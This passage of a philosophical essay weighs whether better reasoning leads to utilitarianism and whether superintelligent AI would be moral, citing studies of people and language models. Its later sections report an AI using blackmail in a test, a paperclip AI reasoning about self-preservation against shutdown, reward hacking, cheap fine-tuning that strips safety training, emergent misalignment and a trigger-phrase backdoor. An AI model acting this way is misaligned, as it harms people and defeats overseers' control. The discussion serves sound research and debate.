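The same research group then developed a better measure, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017). They asked 960 people to rate 77 statements and kept the nine that worked best. Five measure impartial beneficence, a willingness to help everyone equally even when it requires personal sacrifice. One is that we ought to feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four measure instrumental harm, a willingness to hurt some people to benefit a larger number. One is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

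A utilitarian should accept both sets of statements, but most people who accept one set aren't much more likely to accept the other. The correlation between the two was .04 in the first sample and .14 in a second sample of 282 people. In that second sample, they also had very different relationships with emotion:

| Other measure | Correlation with impartial beneficence | Correlation with instrumental harm |
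|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and concern for others | .33 | −.16 |
| Feeling close to all humanity | .33 | −.19 |
| Psychopathic traits | .09 (not significant) | .30 |
| Share of a $100 bonus they say they would donate | .40 | .03 (not significant) |
| Enjoyment of effortful thinking | .06 (not significant) | −.03 (not significant) |
| Agreement with a full statement of utilitarianism | .37 | .16 |

People who feel more concern for others are therefore more likely to accept that everyone counts equally, as the argument predicts for step 3. But they are less willing to harm one person to help others, which utilitarianism sometimes requires. The five steps include no argument for this requirement, so it isn't surprising that sympathetic people often reject it.

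The link with concern is modest, accounting for about 11% of the variation, and it doesn't show which attitude causes the other. Impartial beneficence was also slightly more common among religious people (r = .15). Many of them may have learned it from the parable of the Good Samaritan, which contains no instruction to maximize total welfare. Only about one in twenty people came close to accepting the whole of utilitarianism, scoring 5 or more on the full 1-to-7 scale.

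### Greene's and Conway's replies

Greene calls the answers "characteristically utilitarian", meaning that they favour the greater good whatever the person's motive. A man who gives to famine relief to impress his neighbours still does what a utilitarian would recommend. This is a fair way to use the term, but answers that are utilitarian only in this sense can't show that people have moved towards utilitarianism.

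Conway, Greene and colleagues gave a more substantial reply in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (2018). They found that philosophers who call themselves utilitarians or consequentialists are especially likely to approve of the sacrifices. They also argued that the usual dilemmas can't distinguish people who approve because they care a lot about saving more lives from people who approve because they have little objection to causing harm.

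To separate these reasons, they used a method called process dissociation, which pairs each dilemma with a version in which the harm does little good. For example, people say whether scientists may kill animals to develop a life-saving drug, and whether they may do it to develop a cosmetic for smooth skin. Suppose that with probability U a person decides by the results, and so accepts the drug testing and rejects the cosmetic testing. Otherwise, with probability D, the person rejects the harm whatever it achieves. If neither applies, the person accepts it. The chances of rejecting the harm are then:

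- cosmetic version: U + (1 − U)D
- drug version: (1 − U)D

U is the rate at which people reject the harm when it does little good, minus the rate at which they reject it when it does a lot. D is the second rate divided by 1 − U. In *Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition*, participants on average rejected the harm 76.1% of the time when it did little good and 43.2% of the time when it did a lot. These averages give U = 0.761 − 0.432 = 0.329 and D = 0.432 ÷ 0.671, or about 0.64.

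Conway and colleagues found that people with antisocial traits had a lower D but not a higher U. Psychopathic traits seem to make people more willing to approve of the sacrifices by weakening their objection to harm, without making them care more about saving lives. This is good evidence that some people who approve of the sacrifices are trying to do the most good.

But a high U doesn't make someone a utilitarian. Many people who believe in strict limits on harming humans would allow animal testing for a vital drug and forbid it for a skin cream. A high U means that they care whether a harm does enough good to justify it, which is compatible with most moral views. The difference between the two versions also varied considerably across pairs of dilemmas, so a person's score may depend on which pairs they see.

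### Do better reasoners give more utilitarian answers?

If careful reasoning produces utilitarian answers, people should give fewer of them when they are rushed or distracted. In *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) review the tests of this prediction. They list 12 studies with the predicted result and 10 without it. The 10 include Greene's own experiment with the stream of digits and two studies of sleep-deprived people.

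In at least one study, more thought led to fewer utilitarian answers. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave a standard trolley dilemma to 119 female students in Japan. The share of utilitarian answers was 52.9% when the students answered intuitively, 43.7% when they deliberated, and 37.0% after group discussion. The sample was small and all from one country, so this doesn't show that deliberation generally works against utilitarianism. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that people only need time to think in order to reach utilitarian judgments.

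Asking people to think about their reasons may also make them pay more attention to moral rules. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments by Nyx Ng and colleagues. They used 48 dilemmas to measure separately how much people responded to consequences, to moral norms and to the difference between acting and doing nothing. Reflecting on reasons increased the response to norms. This makes sense if rules against killing also have reasons behind them. For example, nobody could feel safe on a footbridge if strangers were free to push them off.

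A different approach is to compare people who reason well with people who don't. One common measure, the Cognitive Reflection Test, uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a bat and ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10p, when it actually costs 5p.

Patil and colleagues ran eight studies of this kind. In the first two, 1,127 people filled in questionnaires about how they think, some of which included logic problems, and another 109 took the Cognitive Reflection Test. Overall, better reasoners didn't clearly give more utilitarian answers to ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. The data were 2.45 times as likely if reasoning and utilitarian answers were unrelated as if they were related, which isn't enough to settle the question. In the next study, of 50 adults, those who approved of more sacrifices had a thicker right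 dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, though thickness is only an indirect sign of how well someone reasons.

The other five studies used process dissociation and had 2,125 participants in total. Some took the same tests as before, and others played games that measure whether people repeat whatever was rewarded last time or plan ahead to find the best choice. Across these measures, people who reasoned more or better were more inclined towards the option that saved more people, but they objected to causing harm no less than others did. This supports Greene's theory better than the earlier studies did, because it suggests that good reasoners give more weight to the benefits and aren't just less squeamish.

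The kind of reasoning seems to matter too. There is some evidence that people who do well on puzzles involving arithmetic are more inclined to maximize benefits, while those who do well on pure logic problems are more inclined both to maximize benefits and to avoid causing harm. Perhaps arithmetic makes people more ready to compare numbers of deaths, and practice in logic makes them more ready to apply any principle consistently.

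Patil and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't study impartial beneficence directly. In the scale's second sample, researchers found no relationship between impartial beneficence and enjoying effortful thought, though people who enjoy thinking hard aren't always good at it. So the best evidence links reasoning to how people weigh harms against benefits, and sympathy to caring about everyone equally. There is little evidence that either leads people to accept both halves of utilitarianism.

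### Do philosophers agree?

Ordinary people may never have thought about ethics for long enough to reach the right conclusion, but moral philosophers have. If good reasoning leads to utilitarianism, we might expect most moral philosophers to be utilitarians.

Most philosophers are not utilitarians. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed nearly 1,800 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries. On normative ethics, about 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from what makes a good character. About 32% favoured deontology, which says that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results, and about 31% favoured consequentialism. Respondents could choose more than one view. Utilitarianism is only one form of consequentialism, so the share of utilitarians must be smaller than 31%.

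The philosophers also answered the two trolley cases differently, much as other people do. About 63% would divert the trolley and 13% wouldn't. In the footbridge case, 22% would push the man and 56% wouldn't.

The survey covered philosophers in every field, many of whom don't work on ethics. In their 2017 study, Kahane and colleagues also gave the Oxford scale to 81 people who do, just over half of them graduate students. These people strongly tended to accept or reject impartial beneficence and instrumental harm together (r = .75), apparently because they had studied ethics and noticed that the two belong to the same theory. But those with more years in philosophy didn't have significantly higher scores (r = .14), so there was no clear sign that training gradually turns people into utilitarians. The researchers deliberately recruited from groups known to favour or oppose utilitarianism,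 so we can't use the sample to estimate how common the view is among ethicists.

A utilitarian can say that philosophers start with common-sense intuitions and then use their skills to defend them. That may be true of many, but utilitarian philosophers may also be defending what they already believed. Unless someone can identify a mistake that two-thirds of the profession are making, the disagreement among philosophers counts against the claim that people with ordinary feelings reliably reach utilitarianism when they reason well, though it doesn't show that utilitarianism is false.

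### How language models answer

Language models now reason much better than they did a few years ago, and Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked whether better reasoning would bring about a "utilitarian turn". They reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers to the switch and footbridge cases than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four OpenAI models and varied the wording. In the switch case, the difference between the models largely depended on the wording. When a user asked whether they should divert the trolley, GPT-4o often refused to answer because of its safety training. When asked whether diverting it was morally permissible, all four models usually gave the utilitarian answer, whether or not they were reasoning models.

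The footbridge results give some support to the idea of a utilitarian turn. Reasoning models tended to give more utilitarian answers than other models across different wordings, but they also often refused to answer or said not to push. Himmelreich concludes that nobody should rely on results from a single prompt.

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), Marraffini and colleagues used the Oxford scale's two-part distinction to test 15 language models. Most of the models strongly favoured impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm. A very sympathetic person would respond in roughly the same way, but this doesn't show that the models feel sympathy. Companies train their models to be helpful and to avoid endorsing harm, which would produce the same pattern.

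Discussion can also change the answers. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), groups of models gave more utilitarian answers than single models did, while the Japanese students gave fewer after talking to one another. A model that has learned to be agreeable might give up even a good objection when another model challenges it, so this difference doesn't show that the models reasoned better than the students.

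All these models were also trained on human writing, which includes many discussions of trolley cases, and then on people's ratings of their answers. A model's answer that diverting the trolley is permissible may therefore reflect what most people who write about the case say. Campolo's proposed test would avoid this problem only if researchers kept human moral opinions out of all the AI's training text, and it is hard to see how the AI could learn much about people without them.

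## Would a more intelligent agent act on what is good?

Suppose a machine worked out that everyone's welfare counts equally and that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. According to step 5, it would then act on what it knew. If it had been making paperclips, it would close its factories and perhaps start treating the sick. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, it might understand what is right and keep making paperclips.

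### Can the thesis be true if there are moral facts?

Bostrom compares his thesis with David Hume's view that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. On Hume's view, a woman who believes her neighbour is lonely will visit him only if she wants to cheer him up, or wants something else from the visit. If Hume was right, a machine won't acquire new motives just by learning moral facts.

But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Bostrom describes three ways in which it could be true even if some beliefs motivate by themselves:

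- The agent has a desire strong enough to override them, as when a smoker feels a real pull to quit but lights another cigarette.
- The agent is extremely intelligent but never acquires those beliefs.
- The agent is so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires, though it is still very good at achieving a goal.

He even allows that there may be moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent might plan extremely well and still lack an ability it needs to understand them, much as a deaf engineer might design an excellent concert hall without having heard music.

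This defence works because the thesis is only about instrumental intelligence, but that also limits what we can learn from the thesis. If intelligence doesn't include the ability to grasp moral facts, a brilliant machine could lack that ability, but we still need to know whether the machines people build will lack it.

### Armstrong's possible agents

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much stupider won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He sets such goals aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. For agents that people could build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals very little.

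He begins with AIXI, a theoretical program that would learn to collect as much reward as possible, whatever the reward was for. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, but we can imagine asking a similar ideal agent to design an ordinary machine that pursues some goal as well as possible in our world. If the ideal agent could succeed, such a machine is possible.

Armstrong also imagines a powerful being that threatens to destroy humanity unless we design an efficient machine with a particular goal, and promises that nobody will ever use the machine. Someone who thinks no intelligent machine could have that goal must believe that we would fail to design one even with a million years and enormous resources.

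His most practical argument is about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions about what would happen. Suppose an oracle predicts that a clinic on a plot of land has a 90% chance of curing 1,000 people, while a factory there has an 80% chance of making 50 million paperclips. An agent that wants cures builds the clinic, which gives an expected 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 cures, and an agent that wants paperclips builds the factory, which gives an expected 0.8 × 50 million = 40 million paperclips. Both agents use the same predictions, and neither has to be more intelligent than a person. Combined with the oracle, either agent would form a superintelligent system with its own goal.

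To reject this argument, someone has to claim that nobody could build an oracle, or that it would stop predicting well when the wrong agent used it. The second claim is very hard to believe. The first is more plausible, because an oracle has to decide which of countless consequences are worth predicting, and it may need values to do that.

Even if Armstrong is right, we can't conclude that dangerous machines are likely. It is possible to build a cathedral out of matchsticks, but nobody expects the next cathedral to be made that way. The debate involves three claims that need different evidence:

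| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A highly intelligent agent with a cruel or pointless goal is possible | A demonstration that every such agent would have to give up its goal |
| Such an agent is likely | Evidence that the methods people use to build AI tend to produce good goals |
| Such an agent is easier to build than one with good goals | Evidence that good goals are easier to instil |

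Bostrom makes the third claim as well as the first. He wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people who move from the first claim to the others without further evidence may overestimate the chance of hostile AI.

### The realist argument

The forum essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives the opposite case in six steps:

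1. There are moral truths.
2. Greater intelligence tends to lead to more true beliefs.
3. It therefore tends to lead to more true moral beliefs.
4. Believing that something is wrong is a very good reason not to do it, and a strong motive too.
5. Superintelligent agents will therefore probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, which are likely to be true.
6. So they will probably be moral.

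The essay accepts that a paperclip-maker may exist somewhere among all possible minds, but argues against Armstrong's claim that intelligence puts very little constraint on goals. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar argument in 2023. Peter Singer suggested in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015) that if good reasoners are better able to be impartial, we have some reason to expect superintelligent beings to do the most good they can.

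Defenders of the third point can appeal to mathematics. A machine clever enough to take over the world would have to know many mathematical truths that nobody can see or touch, so it might discover moral truths too. But however long she thinks, a consistent egoist may never run into the kind of contradiction that usually reveals a mathematician's mistakes.

One commenter on the essay objected that these are only tendencies and may be weak. Suppose a superintelligent agent has an 80% chance of discovering the moral truth, an 80% chance of being motivated by it once discovered, and an 80% chance of that motive outweighing its others. The chance that it acts morally for this reason is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. That would still constrain the agent much more than Armstrong allows, but not enough to justify feeling safe.

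Häggström (2021) says in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument requires that moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that anyone who knows them is compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

He illustrates the third requirement with a machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or greatly reduce the world's pleasure. But it might see no reason to care, because neither fact affects how many games it wins. Häggström agrees that a paperclip-maker would give up its goal if all three requirements were met. He doubts that they are, but thinks we should give some probability to each possibility.

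A moral superintelligence might not be good for humans either. Häggström points out that if classical utilitarianism is true, such a machine would have strong reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best arrangement, so we would all die. Bostrom once suggested that people who can choose the machine's values could compromise by keeping the Milky Way for humans and having the machine maximize pleasure in the other hundred billion or so galaxies. But a machine that always maximized total welfare would use our galaxy too, unless leaving it to us produced more welfare.

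### How many philosophers accept the premises?

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey for the views of metaethicists, the philosophers who study what morality is and how we could know about it:

| View | Accept it or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65% |
| Moral anti-realism | 26% |
| Moral internalism | 41% |
| Moral externalism | 45% |

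Externalists think someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without having any motive to do it. If metaethicists' views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) would accept both. The real share is probably lower, since Dung says realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

If moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks, as the age of a rock is, it is unclear why knowing them must motivate anyone. If moral judgments instead express the speaker's own attitudes, it is easy to see why they motivate, but there may be no independent moral truth for a machine to discover. The realist argument works only if moral truths are independent of our attitudes and still motivate everyone who knows them. Some philosophers believe this, and they may be right, but it isn't the standard view.

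### The amoralist

Many internalists hold only that moral judgments motivate agents who meet some condition, such as being practically rational or psychologically normal, which a paperclip-maker might not meet. Many also accept that other motives can outweigh a moral one. Dung assumes a stronger version, on which sincerely judging that one ought to do something always motivates, because it makes his own case harder to prove. He argues that even this version doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be moral.

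Suppose Victor, a professor of ethics, writes admired papers about promises and gives his friends excellent advice about whether they must keep theirs, but feels no pull at all to keep his own. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist. Dung says psychopaths may be real examples.

Externalists say that Victor knows what he ought to do and doesn't care. Strong internalists don't usually deny that people like Victor could exist, but they say he isn't sincerely judging that he ought to keep his promises. Perhaps he uses "ought" only to report what other people call right, or hasn't fully grasped what the word means, but he will break his promises whichever view is right.

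Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgment, but not that it would spare anyone. Similarly, nobody who eats steak is a vegetarian, but that doesn't mean a man who learns all about vegetarianism will stop eating steak.

A realist could answer that the machine lacks genuine moral beliefs and so can't know the moral truth. But the realist then has to show that a very intelligent machine would acquire genuine moral beliefs, and not just Victor's skill at talking and reasoning about morality. Dung points out that Victor lacks the right kind of motivation, and that this has nothing to do with how intelligent he is.

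Pearce claims that agony motivates any mind that fully understands it. This claim is stronger than a rule for using the words "moral judgment", because it predicts what would happen inside a mind. If it were true, it would support step 5 in a way that a definition can't. But it needs evidence about how minds work, and people who seem to understand suffering but are indifferent to it are evidence against the claim.

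### Does the case for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Vincent Müller and Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They support this by pointing out that people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand could come to see this as a waste of a life and do something else. They think a machine far more intelligent than people in nearly every respect should be able to do this too. To keep its old goal, the machine would have to be unable to reflect, choose not to reflect, never change its mind, or change its mind without acting differently. Müller and Cannon find all of these implausible because people sometimes reflect, change their minds and act accordingly.

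Müller and Cannon also describe a superintelligent Go player. According to the usual argument, it could realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone might therefore help. They ask why it couldn't also realize that killing everyone is bad.

Häggström replies that the machine could certainly consider the idea that killing everyone is bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", that idea is false when killing everyone doesn't make the machine lose any games. An intelligent machine would avoid this false belief just as it would avoid believing that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström acknowledges that this reply fails if there is an objective sense of "bad" that the machine can discover and that motivates it.

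Dung argues that the orthogonality thesis is about how intelligence relates to goals, not to moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and be able to revise its goals, but have no motive to revise them.

Müller and Cannon doubted that instrumental intelligence is enough to threaten humanity, noting that a chess program plays brilliantly but has no knowledge of the world beyond the board. Their doubt was reasonable when the best examples of such intelligence played a single game, but language models now write programs and make plans on a very wide range of subjects. If this skill counts as instrumental intelligence, then instrumental intelligence doesn't have to be narrow.

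The human examples remain a problem for Dung, because people seem to change even their deepest goals. He suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives for food and air, which nobody gives up through reasoning. But a hunger striker is still hungry and may starve for a cause she adopted as an adult, so eating doesn't seem to be her final goal. Dung also suggests, more convincingly, that an AI's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning, even if a person's don't.

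### Why an agent might protect its goals

Suppose someone asks an AI whose only goal is making paperclips to adopt the goal of protecting forests instead. Häggström says that it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and that its only standard is the number of paperclips. It would make fewer paperclips if it switched goals, so it normally won't switch. Bostrom likewise argues that nearly any agent has a reason to keep its final goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later.

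This reasoning sometimes supports changing the goal. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become compassionate, and one that saves memory by deleting a part of its goal that will probably never matter. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) focuses on how other agents will react. A paperclip-maker could promise its programmers that it will look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them, so it might need to make itself care about them.

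Suppose a paperclip-making AI would make 100 million paperclips with its present goal but has only a 10% chance of not being switched off, so it expects to make 10 million. If it gave the programmers' wishes equal weight and let them check its code, it would make only 60 million but have a 90% chance of staying on. It would then expect to make 54 million, so it has a good reason to change.

For this to work, other agents must be able to see at least part of the machine's goal, and the machine must care how they treat it. Miller and colleagues conclude that a machine far more powerful than everyone else would have no such reason to change its goal. A machine with a few strong rivals might change its goal somewhat, and one that barely survived among thousands of equals might give up nearly all of it. They say this contradicts a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which any level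 of intelligence can be combined with any goal in any environment. The weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment is unaffected.

It also gives little support to step 5. The machine in the example comes to care about people because this protects its paperclips, not because it learns that people matter. Another machine might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, because this could deter attackers. Pressure from other agents could make a machine kind or vindictive, depending on which is more useful to it.

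In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig disputes the assumptions about goals behind the claim that an agent must judge every new goal by its present one. He argues that a general AI may well change its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. For example, a man whose aim in life is to serve the spirit of a river will need a new aim if he learns that there is no such spirit. A machine's goal could fail in the same way if it referred to something that turned out not to exist. This kind of discovery wouldn't stop a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, since paperclips exist.

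The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips couldn't see that protecting nature is a better goal. Häggström replied that if it switched goals for this reason, making paperclips was never its only final goal. He now admits that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal. The arguments that agents will protect their goals are therefore good evidence about agents that consistently pursue one clear goal. A system with many vague and conflicting aims, as people have, might change them much more easily, though not necessarily for the better.

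### Do values and knowledge develop together?

Someone can accept that an intelligent but cruel agent is possible and still think it unlikely. One reason, which Railton (2020) suggests in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, is that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other so closely that we couldn't remove the second without damaging the first.

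Babies have to understand the people around them to understand much else. By nine months they can recognize what others are trying to do, and they later learn that other people may want and believe different things than they do. They also watch how adults treat other people and use this to decide whom to learn from. By age three or four, they object to an adult's rule if they think it causes harm or is unfair. They develop this moral judgment as they learn about people, so nobody has to add a separate set of moral principles afterwards.

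Railton also points to research on psychopaths, who often struggle to pay attention, control impulses and foresee bad outcomes, including for themselves. Manipulative people can do very well by exploiting a community that others have built, but he doubts that a community of such people could learn as much. For example, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each used it only to get ahead.

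This is good evidence that moral understanding is useful, but a con artist also needs to know what people want and whom they trust. Railton says a machine could respond to moral considerations without sharing anyone's feelings, provided it modelled other people's goals and gave those goals weight for their own sake. The evidence about learning mostly supports the modelling, which helps the machine predict people, and giving their goals weight is a separate step. Dung adds that Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence must be moral. A machine that no longer needs partners may also stop benefiting from a trusting community.

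*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that intelligence can't work without values because of the frame problem, the difficulty of knowing what to ignore. Living things evolved preferences that quickly rule out most options. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating whether it is poisonous. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would lack these preferences. To protect its factory, it would have to consider termites, rust, floods, software bugs and endless other dangers. Replacing wood with metal to stop termites would also increase the risk of rust.

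Heylighen says that language models avoid this problem because they learn values and knowledge from the same texts. In his example, a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory will discuss wire and machinery, but it will never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

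He is probably right that an intelligent system needs shortcuts to pick out a few sensible options, but those shortcuts don't have to be moral. Armstrong points out that people work ingeniously on tasks they don't care about when someone pays or threatens them. An engineer who designs a paperclip factory for a salary uses her practical sense without valuing paperclips. Some people have organized the logistics of genocide as part of their job, so ordinary human shortcuts don't reliably rule out even the worst plans.

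Heylighen also overstates how reliably language models choose the decent option. The early version of Claude in Anthropic's test sometimes used blackmail, although most of the texts it learned from presumably condemn blackmail. Human writing contains a lot of moral advice, but also thrillers, propaganda and many discussions of superintelligent AIs that maximize paperclip production.

### What trained systems show

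Dung notes that engineers who use reinforcement learning can reward a system for almost anything, and that the system can become excellent at getting the reward even when the behaviour is pointless. Some programs rewarded for points in a video game have learned to go round in circles collecting them instead of playing the game properly, and becoming more skilled didn't lead them to evaluate whether this was worthwhile.

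This supports the thesis for narrow tasks. Dung says it is still an open question whether people could use almost any reward to train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only some rewards produce such broad ability, intelligence would put some limits on goals, though those limits might have nothing to do with morality.

Language models have much broader abilities. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable models in public use tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. This would support the realist if the models agreed better because they were more capable, but Myers and Everett attribute the agreement largely to companies' safety training. A capable model that hasn't had this training, or has had it removed, doesn't show the same agreement.

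Myers and Everett also found that people tend to assume that intelligence brings morality. In one of their pilot studies, participants rated an AI similar to current models, then read that a breakthrough had rapidly made it more intelligent. They now rated it as more moral, even though they had learned nothing about its values. This may help explain why the realist argument sounds natural, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

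Researchers can test the connection more directly by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) did this for less than $200 in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. Their model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two tests, but did about as well as before on general tests of ability. It lost a good habit without becoming less capable, though a model that obeys harmful requests doesn't necessarily have bad values of its own.

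In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and didn't know about. The model's answers to questions on unrelated subjects then sometimes included dangerous advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. The effect was weaker in some other models. It disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, so the flaws alone didn't cause it.

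These results don't fit the idea that values in trained systems vary independently of each other. If they did, training on examples of bad code should have affected only the code the model wrote. Instead, several kinds of bad behaviour appeared together, as if the model had learned to act like a malicious person. Heylighen's view helps explain this, because a model trained on human writing would learn that people who secretly sabotage others' work often behave badly in other ways too. But the results only connect values with each other, and don't show that good values are connected with intelligence.

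The effect can also be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour in an affected model. This counts against Bostrom's remark that simple goals would be easier to create than human-like ones, at least for machines that learn from human writing. It seems fairly easy to get such a machine to behave decently most of the time, and harder to make it care only about sand. It is much less clear whether the good behaviour lasts in unfamiliar situations or under pressure.

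Another of Betley's experiments provides the most direct evidence about step 5. The researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. The model then gave malicious answers to other questions when the phrase was present, and behaved normally otherwise. The model itself was the same in both cases, so whatever it had learned about right and wrong was still stored in it when it behaved badly. A strong internalist can say that it never made a sincere moral judgment in either case. If so, a system can learn a great deal about morality, and answer most moral questions well, without the kind of judgment that is supposed to guarantee good behaviour.
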